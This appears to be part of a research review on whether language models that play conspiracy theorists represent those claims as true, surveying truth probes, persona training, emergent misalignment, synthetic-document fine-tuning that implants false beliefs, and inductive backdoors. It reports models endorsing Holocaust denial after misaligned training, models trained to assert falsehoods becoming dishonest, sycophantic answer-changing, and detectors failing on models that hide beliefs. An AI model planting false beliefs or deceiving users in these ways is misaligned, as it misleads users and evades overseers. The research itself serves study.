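In practice the results would be messier. *SteeringControl* (2025) tested five steering methods on two models and found that steering one behaviour can severely disturb others, depending on the method, model and behaviour. A rise in B might be such a side effect, so the unrelated claims are necessary. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) covered 150 concepts in three small models and found that success rose with steering strength, then fell as the steering became excessive. An experimenter would therefore have to try a range of strengths and compare A, B and the unrelated claims at each.

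A single fact may also be harder to steer than a character. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes a small test that tried to make models call a caracara, a bird of prey, an owl, using a direction derived from contrasting "owl" with "hawk". Smaller models gave the wrong answer, but larger ones became incoherent before they did. The test covered only one question and one method, and Beaglehole and colleagues found that larger and newer models were easier to steer towards the 512 concepts they tested. If steering does change a capable model's tone more easily than its facts, then steering one into a conspiracy theorist's voice could leave most of what it represents about the Moon unchanged.

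## Whether a model that speaks as a believer represents the claims as true

A model playing a conspiracy theorist might assert that NASA faked the Moon landings and still represent the claim as false, much as an actor can say a line without believing it. If the model also came to represent the claim as true, changing how it speaks might not be enough to remove that representation. Researchers try to tell these cases apart with truth probes.

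### How a truth probe works

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built probes for Meta's Llama 2 models from statements that the models were very likely to understand, such as which country a city is in. The method has four steps:

1. Write many statements and label each one true or false.
2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, at the token that ends the statement.
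3. Train a classifier to predict the labels from the activations.
4. Apply the classifier to new statements.

They chose the end of the statement because an experiment showed that a model's answer depends on information stored there. While the model read that Chicago is in Canada, they replaced some of its activations with those from a sentence saying that Toronto is in Canada. Replacing the activations at the end of the sentence made the model more likely to call the Chicago statement true.

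The classifier is often a logistic regression,

logit P(true) = w · h + b,

where h is the list of activations and training sets the weights w and the constant b. If a model used only two numbers per token, with w = (0, 2) and b = −3, then a statement with activations (3, 2) would score 1, a probability of 0.73.

Raw scores from different models aren't comparable, so researchers may rescale them:

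reading = (s − F) / (T − F),

where s is the statement's score, and F and T are the average scores of known false and known true statements. A typical falsehood then reads 0 and a typical truth reads 1.

### What else a probe might track

The main objection is that a probe may track how plausible a statement sounds rather than whether it is true. True statements are usually probable text, but negation can reverse this. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest Llama 2 model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though "France" makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark found that the probability of a statement correlated with its truth at 0.85 for statements about cities and at −0.63 for their negations. A probe that tracked only probability would therefore tend to misclassify the negated statements. Probes they trained on one kind of statement also worked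 on other kinds, and they concluded that large enough models represent truth. But in a middle layer of a smaller model, the direction that separated true from false city statements was almost at right angles to the one for the negations.

These checks don't separate truth from popular opinion. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) warns that probes probably capture an overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs. It is both true and widely accepted that the Moon landings happened, so a probe that classifies the hoax claim as false may only be detecting that most people reject it. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) discusses another objection, that a probe could pick up what a person mentioned in the text would believe.

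A model could learn a truth direction from which statements tend to appear together in text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network on text in which true statements appeared with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. The network first memorised individual facts, then learned to separate true from false because this helped it predict what came next. If large models learn the distinction in the same way, conspiracy claims might all score low on the truth direction partly because they appear in the same kinds of text.

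A model may also have several directions for truth. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that probes trained on one kind of truth worked well on others, including truths inside fiction, such as Frodo carrying the Ring to Mordor. But the probes scored only about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, on two kinds of dishonesty: changing an answer to agree with a user, and pretending to be a dishonest person when prompted to. Speaking as a conspiracy theorist resembles both fiction and pretence, so a "true" reading might mean "true in this character's world", or the probe might not work here.

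In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on models trained to hide beliefs that their written reasoning revealed. Every detector based on activations did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. Cooney concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. Probe readings are more useful alongside tests of behaviour.

### Fifteen historical characters

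Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, combined the two. They had models play ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five invented characters such as a Victorian spiritualist. They mainly used Llama 3.3 70B and repeated the key tests on Qwen 3 8B.

For each character, the researchers generated 120 statements that the character would have believed and 120 that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that an invisible "aether" carries light waves. All the statements are false and the two sets cover similar topics, so neither truth nor topic should explain a difference between the sets.

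They compared five ways of changing a model:

- a prompt describing the character;
- up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, placed in the prompt without the character's name;
- fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character;
- Open Character Training, a deeper method that teaches a model to prefer answers fitting a written account of the character's voice and worldview, then fine-tunes it on self-descriptions in character;
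- training on bad medical advice, which causes emergent misalignment and gives the model no historical character.

Judged by behaviour, the first and third methods worked almost perfectly. Llama answered questions about its identity in character 100% of the time with the descriptive prompt, 98% of the time after persona fine-tuning, and 50% of the time with the biographical questions and answers.

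Sturgeon and colleagues tested how firmly a model held a claim by inserting the claim as the model's own earlier answer, then asking whether the model was sure and adding that many experts disagreed. In a separate test, they asked the model a question whose answer depended on the claim. Another language model judged the replies.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Falsehoods measured by the probe | Shift towards "true" | Claims defended | Later answers consistent with the claim |
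|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | Those the character believed | 0.05 | 14% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | Those the character believed | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | Denial of atrocities and praise for those responsible | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After persona fine-tuning, falsehoods that the character believed scored 0.43 on the probe, and truths that the character would have accepted scored 0.86. Training had raised the score of the falsehoods by only 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 beforehand, well above a typical falsehood. These are errors that educated people once made, so their starting score fits the objection that probes partly track plausibility.

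The fine-tuned model seldom defended those errors, but it didn't give in to every challenge, since it defended the truths 65% of the time. It defended only 0.5% of the falsehoods that the character would have rejected. It often stayed in character while retracting a claim, so its low rate of defending the believed falsehoods doesn't mean that it had dropped the character.

Prompts had a subtler effect, lowering the probe's scores for both kinds of falsehood, but less for the falsehoods the character believes. On Qwen, biographical facts about the right character produced this difference, while facts about the other characters didn't. The model therefore seems to use what it knows about the character, but the character's beliefs don't score in the range of true statements.

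A second classifier separated the believed falsehoods from the rejected ones with 95% accuracy, using a direction nearly at right angles to the truth direction. Sturgeon and colleagues take this as evidence that a model represents what a character would endorse separately from what is true. But their instructions for generating the statements specified outdated theories for one set and fabricated events, among other things, for the other, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise these types of falsehood.

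Open Character Training went further than role-play. The model also became 37.5 percentage points more likely than the original to deny modern truths. But the size of the shift in the probe's readings is uncertain. Elsewhere, the paper describes the table's 0.12 as the difference between the shifts for believed and rejected falsehoods at layer 30. In a check on the original Llama, a probe trained on plain text performed no better than chance around that layer on statements in chat format. At layer 56, where the probe worked, the difference was 0.20 for Open Character Training and about zero for persona fine-tuning. These results support the ranking of the two methods more strongly than the exact figures.

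None of the study's 30 characters, which include fictional and contemporary ones, is a modern conspiracy theorist. A model could predict Darwin's errors from the date, because most of them were the accepted view in 1882. It would have to predict a conspiracy theorist's claims from something else, such as distrust, because conspiracy theorists reject the accepted view. Open Character Training with a conspiracy theorist as the character would be a more direct test.

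### Historical denial and conspiracy theories

The tests of emergent misalignment included conspiracy claims. Sturgeon and colleagues generated 200 pairs of true and false statements for each of 12 categories and took a thirteenth category, ordinary facts, from existing data. They then compared three models before and after training on bad medical advice.

The historical denial category includes claims that the Holocaust was exaggerated and that Auschwitz was only a labour camp. One of the published examples, that the Holocaust was invented to justify the creation of Israel, is a full conspiracy theory. A separate category for conspiracy theories includes claims that the Moon landing was staged, that the Earth is flat, and that climate change is a hoax for controlling populations.

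| False claims | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical denial | +0.41 | +0.16 | +0.29 |
| Praise for perpetrators of atrocities | +0.25 | +0.13 | +0.27 |
| Conspiracy theories | +0.18 | +0.02 | +0.16 |
| Betrayal is acceptable | +0.07 | −0.07 | +0.13 |
| Kindness is foolish | +0.04 | +0.08 | +0.12 |
| Basic moral claims reversed | +0.18 | +0.06 | +0.05 |
| Simple factual errors, such as a wrong capital city | +0.08 | −0.02 | +0.01 |

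The shift for historical denial was the largest in all three models. The original probes gave even larger shifts, including 0.48 for Llama, so the result isn't an artifact of fitting a new probe to each model. But the training also rotated the truth direction. In Llama, the cosine similarity between the old and new directions (1 if identical, 0 if at right angles) was 0.58, compared with 0.97 after persona fine-tuning.

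The evidence is much weaker for the other conspiracy theories. In Llama, they shifted clearly more than simple factual errors but only slightly more than claims about betrayal and kindness. In Qwen 2.5 they shifted no more than reversed moral claims, and in Qwen 3 they barely shifted. If the training had strengthened a general conspiracy mindset, the Moon hoax and similar claims should have risen about as much as Holocaust denial. The two categories that rose most involve extreme cruelty, so the shared variable may have more to do with malice than with distrust of official accounts.

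Llama's 56% defense rate also covers all 13 categories of claims, not just conspiracy claims, and the misaligned models defended even simple factual errors at high rates. A general tendency to defend any claim doesn't fully explain this, since Llama defended ordinary truths only 35% of the time.

The amount of training doesn't fully explain the contrast with role-play. Sturgeon and colleagues used the same number of examples to train a historical character and to induce emergent misalignment. Misalignment shifted the probe's readings more in three of four comparisons, and the misaligned model defended its false claims far more often in all four. The researchers suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes the model's worldview.

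### Training a model to say what it doesn't believe

*Knowingly Wrong* suggests another way a model's statements can differ from its representations. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on false but harmless answers. The more wrong the answers were, the more misaligned the model became on unrelated questions. With mathematics problems as training data, 4% of the model's answers were misaligned after training on mildly wrong solutions, compared with over 60% after training on the most wrong ones.

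They then changed one fact at a time, using 12 facts chosen mainly for how strongly the model preferred the true version. One set of training answers came from a model told to assert the false version and never admit that it was false. The other came from a model given a coherent account of a world in which it was true. The researchers removed these instructions before training, so the trained model saw only questions and answers. They measured how much of the original belief survived as

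(average probe score of true version − average probe score of false version) / spread of scores on unrelated text.

A positive number means the true version still reads as truer. All the models trained in the first way asserted the false fact, but those that kept more of the original belief were more misaligned. Across the facts, the correlation between surviving belief and misalignment was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. The one exception was a fact about Pluto, which left the model more misaligned than its surviving belief predicted. The coherent account usually made the false version read as truer and caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

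So a model trained to assert the Moon hoax might still represent the landings as real, and this mismatch might do damage. This doesn't contradict the finding that misaligned models represent Holocaust denial as closer to true. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured how the model represented the fact it was trained to deny, while Sturgeon and colleagues measured claims outside the medical training data. A model that learns to state what it represents as false may take on a dishonest character that affects how it treats other subjects. Directions for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism shifted most in the first experiment, but this is only indirect evidence for that explanation.

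### Conversations that invert the reading

Prompts and persona fine-tuning barely made false claims read as true in Sturgeon and colleagues' experiments, but a conversation can have a much larger effect. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma 3 27B with yes-or-no questions, some about general facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and others about the topic of the conversation.

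They attached both possible answers to each question and recorded the activations at "Yes" or "No". The margin for a set of questions is

M = sum over questions of [score(factual answer) − score(non-factual answer)].

It is positive when the factual answers read as more factual overall, and negative when the reading inverts.

A simple probe failed an early test in which a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included two examples of reversed answers. The probe's reading of unrelated facts inverted too. It had probably learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the probe had to find a direction that stayed the same when the expected answers were reversed.

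Even with this improved probe, the readings for questions on the conversation's own topic inverted in two conversations. The model discussed its consciousness in one and described the spiritual power of chakras in the other, where it ended up calling itself a god. The readings for general facts stayed roughly the same in both, and the model's answers followed a similar pattern.

| Questions | Correct answers with no conversation | Correct answers afterwards |
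|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% after either conversation |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% |
| Chakras | 78% | 0% |

The chakra conversation is a better comparison for conspiracy beliefs than the one about a model's consciousness, where the right answers are open to dispute. But the chakra conversation was about spiritual claims rather than secret plots.

The researchers replayed existing text for both conversations as if Gemma had written it, and got similar results when they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself. Science fiction stories had much less effect. The readings hardly changed after a story about a civilisation inside the Sun. They changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model, but far less than after the conversations. The stories also contained unusual claims, so having such claims in the prompt isn't enough to produce the full effect.

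The changes also didn't behave like settled beliefs. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the reading switched back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Adding an exchange in which the model criticised its own statements about chakras partly reversed the change in the reading. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing, not that its underlying knowledge has changed. Jayabahu (2026) argues in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that a probe may be tracking the expected answer, so an inverted reading doesn't show that the model no longer represents the truth.

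### Why the two studies differ

The models' earlier answers may explain part of the difference. Lampinen and colleagues measured claims that the model had apparently just defended. In Sturgeon and colleagues' study, the biographical facts and fine-tuning answers mostly established who the character was. The published examples of training questions are about the character's identity, whether people can change, and a smell that brings back memories. A model trained on such answers has to infer that Darwin believed in the aether. If it had first defended the aether over a long conversation, that claim might have inverted too.

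Another difference between the claims is that Gemma answered only 78% of the chakra questions correctly before the conversation, compared with 99% of the general ones, so its initial representation of the chakra claims may have been easier to overturn. Accuracy on the Moon landings is probably closer to that on the general questions. However, a conspiratorial conversation would be about the Moon landings, and both conversations affected claims about their own topics most.

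The difference in results is less likely to come from where the researchers took their readings. Sturgeon and colleagues usually placed the statement in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues read the model's own answer, where a probe might respond to whether the answer suits the speaker. But Sturgeon and colleagues' results didn't change significantly when they placed statements in the model's message.

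The two studies suggest that giving a model a character doesn't by itself make the model represent the character's beliefs as true, but that having it argue for particular claims can do so temporarily. For a model playing a conspiracy theorist, this would favour the common-cause account of why the claims appear together, with the role affecting whichever claims the conversation brings up. This conclusion is tentative because the studies used different models and probes and few conversations, and neither had a model play a modern conspiracy theorist.

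### Moving one claim and reading another

Neither study tested whether adopting one conspiracy claim changes the truth reading of another. Sturgeon and colleagues changed the model's whole character or trained it on medical advice, then measured many claims. Lampinen and colleagues measured claims about the conversation's topic and general facts, but not other unusual claims. If a conversation about the Moon hoax also raised the reading of the microchip claim, that would be new evidence that the two are connected, though the rise could also come from what the conversation implies about the kind of speaker the model is playing.

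An experiment by Schouten and colleagues comes closer to the necessary intervention. They gave Llama 2 13B premises and conclusions from school science, for example that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that its shortest day is therefore in December. They then changed the activations for the premise, but not its words, so that it read as less true. Truth readings fell by up to about ten percentage points for conclusions that followed from the premise and rose for conclusions that contradicted it. So changing the truth reading of one statement can change that of another.

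The same design would work with a prompt that states the Moon hoax claim and then the microchip claim. The words stay the same, so the prompt gives the same clues about the speaker before and after the change. But making the first claim read as true could also make the speaker seem more reliable, and so make the second claim seem more credible. Attributing the claims to two unrelated speakers would reduce this problem.

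The experiment would also need the comparison claims about flu vaccines and the dark side of the Moon, because in some of Schouten and colleagues' tests on the smaller Llama 2 7B, an unrelated premise changed the reading about as much as a relevant one did.

An invented conspiracy theory would be worth testing alongside famous ones. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that treating unfamiliar, invented statements as true generally disturbed a model's other beliefs more than treating familiar fictional statements as true. The Moon hoax probably appears so often in training text that models can treat it as true in one context without changing much else. A new theory has no established character or body of text behind it, so treating it as true might affect more of a model's other beliefs.

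## Fine-tuning experiments: whether a trained-in belief spreads

A prompt that mentions the Moon hoax gives a model information about the speaker. After fine-tuning, an experimenter can ask about vaccines in a prompt that mentions no conspiracy theory or speaker, so any change in the answer must come from the changed parameters. Fine-tuning is closer than prompting to the intervention in the worked example.

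Fine-tuning is still an imperfect test of whether a belief spreads, because the training texts also imply a kind of author, and the model may learn to answer like that author. The results therefore depend a lot on the kind of text the experimenters used.

### Implanting one claim with documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on many generated documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time:

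1. They described, in several paragraphs, a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences.
2. A language model listed kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, then wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and revised them to fit the description.
3. They put a marker before each document and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the model tended to bring up the claim in answers to unrelated questions.
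4. They trained the model to predict all this text.

The examples, such as the claims that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F and that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, are not conspiracy theories.

They compared this with prompting and with directly editing the model's parameters. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive prompts for each claim and kept the best one. For editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes the parameters one short factual sentence at a time.

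Some tests checked whether the model used the claim without a reminder, for example when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. In others, the researchers challenged the claim, either by telling the model that its training had included something false and to reason from first principles, or by having a second model argue against the claim for four turns. They also applied truth probes.

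Direct editing did badly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a claim without the rest. With prompting, the model used the claim in its code and estimates, and an ordinary truth probe usually classified the claim as true, but the model often gave it up when challenged. After document training, the model also used the claim widely, and it usually kept the claim when challenged.

Slocum and colleagues then tried a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 claims that they had not implanted. They tested each claim with a probe trained on the other 59. The probe still identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events. Even where the probe succeeded, the model may not have disbelieved the claim.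 The generated documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have responded to that.

A trained-in claim spreads to its consequences. Training a model on a false law of gravity even changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But the descriptions of each imagined world already included some consequences, so the training documents may have contained part of what the tests measured. A claim and its consequences are also much more closely related than the claims that the Moon landing was faked and that vaccines contain microchips. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they studied isolated facts, not connected systems of belief.

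### Why a flat Earth would be hard to implant

Document training failed mainly on claims that contradict basic scientific or historical knowledge. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. The probability the model assigned to a false claim before training explained roughly 60% of the variation in success on most tests. Implausible claims also needed more varied documents. For one of them, the share of answers that fitted the claim fell from 80% to 50% when training repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones.

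A likely reason is that such claims conflict with so much else the model has learned. A flat Earth is incompatible with time zones, satellites and the routes of long flights, and an opponent can raise any of these. One of the more plausible claims was that a particular golfer turned down a move to a rival league, and very little else depends on whether he did. If this is the reason, the brittleness suggests that the model's ordinary beliefs are linked. But repetition in the training text could be the cause instead, as with the facts that Xu and colleagues tested.

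A conspiracy theory, unlike a false law of gravity, lets believers dismiss contrary evidence as part of the cover-up. Fine-tuning a model on documents that describe such a cover-up might make it harder to argue the model out of a belief in a flat Earth, but Slocum and colleagues did not test this.

Brittleness would also complicate testing whether a belief spreads. If a model only partly adopts the belief that the Moon landings were faked, and its view of vaccines stays the same, the new belief may have been too weak to affect others.

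### A false fact supplied in the prompt

Document training requires a new training run for each claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would adopt any claim placed in a marked slot in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact in the slot before each document, and then filled the slot with facts the model had never seen.

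A response counted as a success only if the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the success rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. But when a user twice insisted that the fact was wrong, the model trained on 10,000 facts abandoned it more readily than models trained on documents about that one fact. Acting on a claim and defending it are therefore partly separate, so a test of conspiracy beliefs should measure both.

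Two of their checks on ordinary document training bear on whether belief spreads. They translated a model's activations into words and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". A model trained on one false fact still produced these words internally when processing a different one, so training had not made it accept falsehoods in general. However, such models became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river. A model trained on the Moon hoax might therefore be more likely to accept that vaccines contain microchips simply because it had become worse at judging what is real.

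### Training on opinions and training on facts

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented in 2026 at the machine learning conference ICML, compares two kinds of training text. In one experiment, the researchers trained models on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative beliefs. This shifted the models' political views, though less on questions further in meaning from the training topics. The training still affected a later task that measured gender bias.

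In the other experiment, the researchers trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The models' attitudes shifted on directly related questions but not on loosely related ones, and their behaviour on later tasks did not change. The study concludes that stated preferences carry over to actions more readily than beliefs implanted as facts do.

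This seems to conflict with the smart oven result, but the later tasks in the ICML study may not have depended as directly on the implanted facts. An oven program needs a baking temperature, so the implanted claim bears directly on that task.

Neither experiment tested conspiracy theories, though documents on overdiagnosis give a reader some reason to distrust doctors. If distrust spread easily between subjects, loosely related answers should have changed too. The contrast also suggests that conversations and documents change different things. A conversation in which the assistant states its opinions is evidence about the assistant's character, while a news article or textbook is mostly evidence about the world. If so, documents would be the better way to change a single belief.

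### Old names for birds

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) give the clearest example of a model inferring much more than its training answers contain. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for a bird species and the assistant gives a name that was used in the 19th century but isn't today. Afterwards, the model often behaved as if it were the 19th century in conversations unrelated to birds. It said that the United States had 38 states and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

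Links between claims can't plausibly explain this, because an old name for a bird is no reason to think that there are 38 states. Both answers fit the same historical period. Training on the former German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia similarly made the model behave as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s.

Betley and colleagues explain the result with Bayes' theorem, much as Bigelow and colleagues did for prompts, but with the training data as the evidence. A modern assistant would almost never give only outdated names, so the data are strong evidence against that character. A 19th-century character and an assistant that is Victorian only about birds fit the data equally well, so only their prior probabilities can favour one over the other. Betley and colleagues suggest that the 19th-century character has the higher prior because the model's original training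 text contained many 19th-century speakers and nobody who was Victorian only about birds. They offer this explanation after the fact and don't claim to be able to predict how a model will generalise from a new dataset.

The same reasoning applies to a model trained to endorse the Moon hoax in its own voice. The model could take on the character of a general believer in conspiracy theories or of someone who accepts only this one. Repeating the endorsement thousands of times doesn't distinguish the two if both would repeat it equally often. With the figures in the worked example, the probability of the microchip claim would rise from 0.125 to 0.53, just as if the model had read the endorsement once in a prompt, and the training would fail as an intervention for the same reason.

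### Training texts that imply a type of writer

Some experiments come closer to the subject of conspiracy theories. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 100 questions about food safety. They trained one version on pseudoscientific answers and another on accurate answers written in the tone of a wellness magazine, which described food as "pure" or "compromised". A language model then scored the trained models' answers on other subjects from 0 (scientific) to 1 (credulous).

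| Subject of the questions | Original score | Change after accurate answers in a wellness tone | Change after pseudoscientific answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.10 | +0.48 | +0.88 |
| Science | 0.06 | +0.24 | +0.91 |
| History | 0.11 | +0.38 | +0.87 |
| Control questions | 0.34 | +0.27 | +0.59 |

The accurate answers gave the model no false claim that could support others, so the changes in that column must come from the tone and the kind of writer it implies. But the control questions also moved by 0.27, which suggests that the scores partly measure tone instead of credulity. A more convincing test scored the models on pushing back when users expressed dangerous delusions. The original model scored 0.74, compared with 0.58 after training on the wellness tone and 0.10 after training on pseudoscience.

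Graham and colleagues also noticed that the pseudoscience model endorsed claims presented as challenges to the mainstream, whether they came from the left or the right, which resembles a conspiracy mindset. A model trained on right-leaning economics, by contrast, engaged with racist pseudoscience when the question sounded academic but resisted conspiracy theories. The character that the training text implies seems to determine which fringe claims a model accepts. The pseudoscience model's score on a school mathematics test also fell by 16 percentage points, so general damage from fine-tuning may explain some of its credulity.

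Joshi, Rando and colleagues found similar evidence earlier in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned Alpaca, an early assistant model, on questions that people often answer wrongly, and tested it on 164 factually unrelated ones. The share of truthful answers fell from 39% to 10% after training on false answers and rose to 74% after training on true ones. Training on ordinary trivia brought no improvement. Training on true answers also improved truthfulness on a held-out group of topics that included conspiracy theories, stereotypes and superstitions. However, the right answer was often "no", so the model may partly have learned to reject the premise of a question.

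Joshi and colleagues also trained tiny networks from scratch on equations by invented speakers, some of whom misunderstood the operators. When certain speakers were reliable about every operator, the network could extend their reliability to operators it hadn't seen them use, but it couldn't do this when each speaker was reliable about different operators. By analogy, a model would learn a general conspiracy theorist only if the writers in its training text who accept one theory also tend to accept others.

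Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, found that training four models on one political topic, such as race, also shifted their answers on others, such as the economy, and looked for a shared cause inside the models. About 4% of the models' neurons (individual units in certain layers) differed between left-leaning and right-leaning versions on all six topics. When the researchers copied the activity of these neurons from a right-leaning version into the original model, its answers moved right in general. But keeping the neurons fixed during training reduced the spread between topics by only 20% on average. The rest could come from links between topics or from shared causes that the method missed.

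A broad shift in a model's views is not always coherent. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one model to prefer sports teams from the US coasts and another to prefer Southern teams, expecting the first to become liberal and the second conservative. Both moved away from the original model's political views, but their answers usually resembled each other and had no clear political direction.

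### Training on one conspiracy theory

No published study appears to have trained a model on one conspiracy theory and then tested its belief in others. The closest is *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023), which trained GPT-4 on 20 theories at once and tested it on five new ones, including the Moon hoax. The model answered truthfully only 7% of the time on open questions worded as in training, but 100% of the time when it had to answer yes or no and explain. It seems mainly to have learned how to respond to a particular question wording. Because the training data combined 20 theories, the result also doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

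A better experiment would train separate copies of a model on different sets of documents and measure belief in vaccine microchips before and after.

| Training documents | If the Moon hoax supports the microchip claim | If the model only infers a type of author |
|---|---|---|
| Moon hoax, treated as fact by many kinds of writer | Belief rises | Little change |
| Moon hoax, in the style of conspiracy websites | Belief rises | Belief rises |
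| True statements about the Moon landings, in the same style | Little change | Belief rises |
| "One side of the Moon never gets sunlight", by many kinds of writer | Little change | Little change |

The first and third rows matter most. Experimenters could vary the writers in the first row with little downside, because Slocum and colleagues found it made no difference whether their documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. A rise in the third row could also come from vocabulary the documents share with texts about microchips. Asking the questions in another language would reduce that overlap.

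A problem specific to the first row is that, if textbooks treat the hoax as established, the model may infer a world where the plot was exposed, and where officials lie but investigators catch them. The experimenters should therefore also measure general distrust. They could use the statements that Corso and colleagues collected, with reversed versions added.

Other measurements would help rule out false positives. The false claim that flu vaccines give people the flu would again serve as a control, and questions about invented places would test whether the model had become worse at distinguishing what is real from what is invented. Each copy should also rate the claims that the other copies learned. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a check of this kind, in which models that had each learned one of four imagined worlds answered questions about the other three.

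The copies must also hold their trained claims equally firmly when the experimenters compare them. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or flattering advice on one subject and measured the same behaviour on others. The two rates followed

Φ⁻¹(rate on the other subject) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, and α and β depend on the pair of subjects. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the same line. They studied behaviour and not beliefs, but if beliefs work similarly, a copy that had absorbed the Moon hoax more thoroughly would show more spread for that reason alone. Testing each copy at several points in its training would allow a comparison at equal levels of belief.

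Finally, the experimenters should repeat the test starting from the microchip claim, and then from an invented plot behind a recent event. Document training works best on claims that are plausible given what a model has already learned, so it might instill a firm belief in an invented plot where belief in the Moon hoax stayed brittle. Generating the documents for one claim cost Slocum and colleagues about $80, so even a dozen training sets would be affordable.

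## Tasks on how models weigh evidence

A conspiratorial worldview is partly a way of treating evidence, and tests of which claims a model accepts can miss it. A model might reject every famous conspiracy theory but still treat coincidences as signs of a plot and denials as proof of a cover-up. Another model, trained to believe in the Moon hoax, might still handle evidence well and give up the claim when shown a good argument against it.

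### How a denial can count as support

A theory about a secret plot predicts that the plotters will deny it, and perhaps that they will plant evidence against it. *The warped epistemology of conspiracy theories* (Blog of the APA, 2020) points out that believers therefore have some reason to discount both. If they use the plot to explain away any evidence against the theory, their belief is self-sealing.

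The philosopher Brian Keeley argued in 1999 that believers can read evidence against a conspiracy theory as evidence for it. *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation* (Napolitano, 2021) tests this idea with the Bayesian rule that an observation supports a theory if it is more likely when the theory is true than when it is false.

Suppose NASA publishes a detailed rebuttal of the claim that it faked the Moon landings. If the landings were real, the probability of a rebuttal is 0.5, since agencies often ignore such claims. If NASA faked them and is covering this up, the probability is 0.9, and if it faked them without a cover-up, 0.1. Then

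P(rebuttal given hoax) = 0.9c + 0.1(1 − c),

where c is the probability that a hoax would come with a cover-up. Two people who give the hoax the same probability beforehand can react to the rebuttal in opposite ways.

| | Expects a cover-up (c = 0.9) | Doesn't expect one (c = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the hoax before the rebuttal | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| P(rebuttal given hoax) | 0.82 | 0.34 |
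| P(rebuttal given real landings) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of the hoax after the rebuttal | 0.29 | 0.15 |

Both people apply Bayes' theorem correctly. They differ only in what they expect plotters to do.

Napolitano doubts that apparent counter-evidence can support a conspiracy theory rather than just being neutral. In the example, the rebuttal supports the hoax theory only because an honest NASA would often have stayed silent. If an honest NASA were certain to publish a rebuttal, it could at best be neutral. The same goes for Moon rocks, which would almost certainly exist if the landings were real.

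Even neutralised evidence can connect one conspiracy theory to another. Poth and Dolega (2022), in *Bayesian Belief Protection*, take the belief that Princess Diana is alive (h) and the belief that the media report reliably (a). Footage of her funeral rules out both being true, so after someone sees it,

P(h given footage) = P(h) × (1 − P(a given h)) / (1 − P(a given h) × P(h)).

If P(h) starts at 0.7, it falls to 0.19 when P(a given h) is 0.9, but only to 0.62 when P(a given h) is 0.3, because the contrary evidence is then explained mostly by the media being unreliable rather than by h being false.

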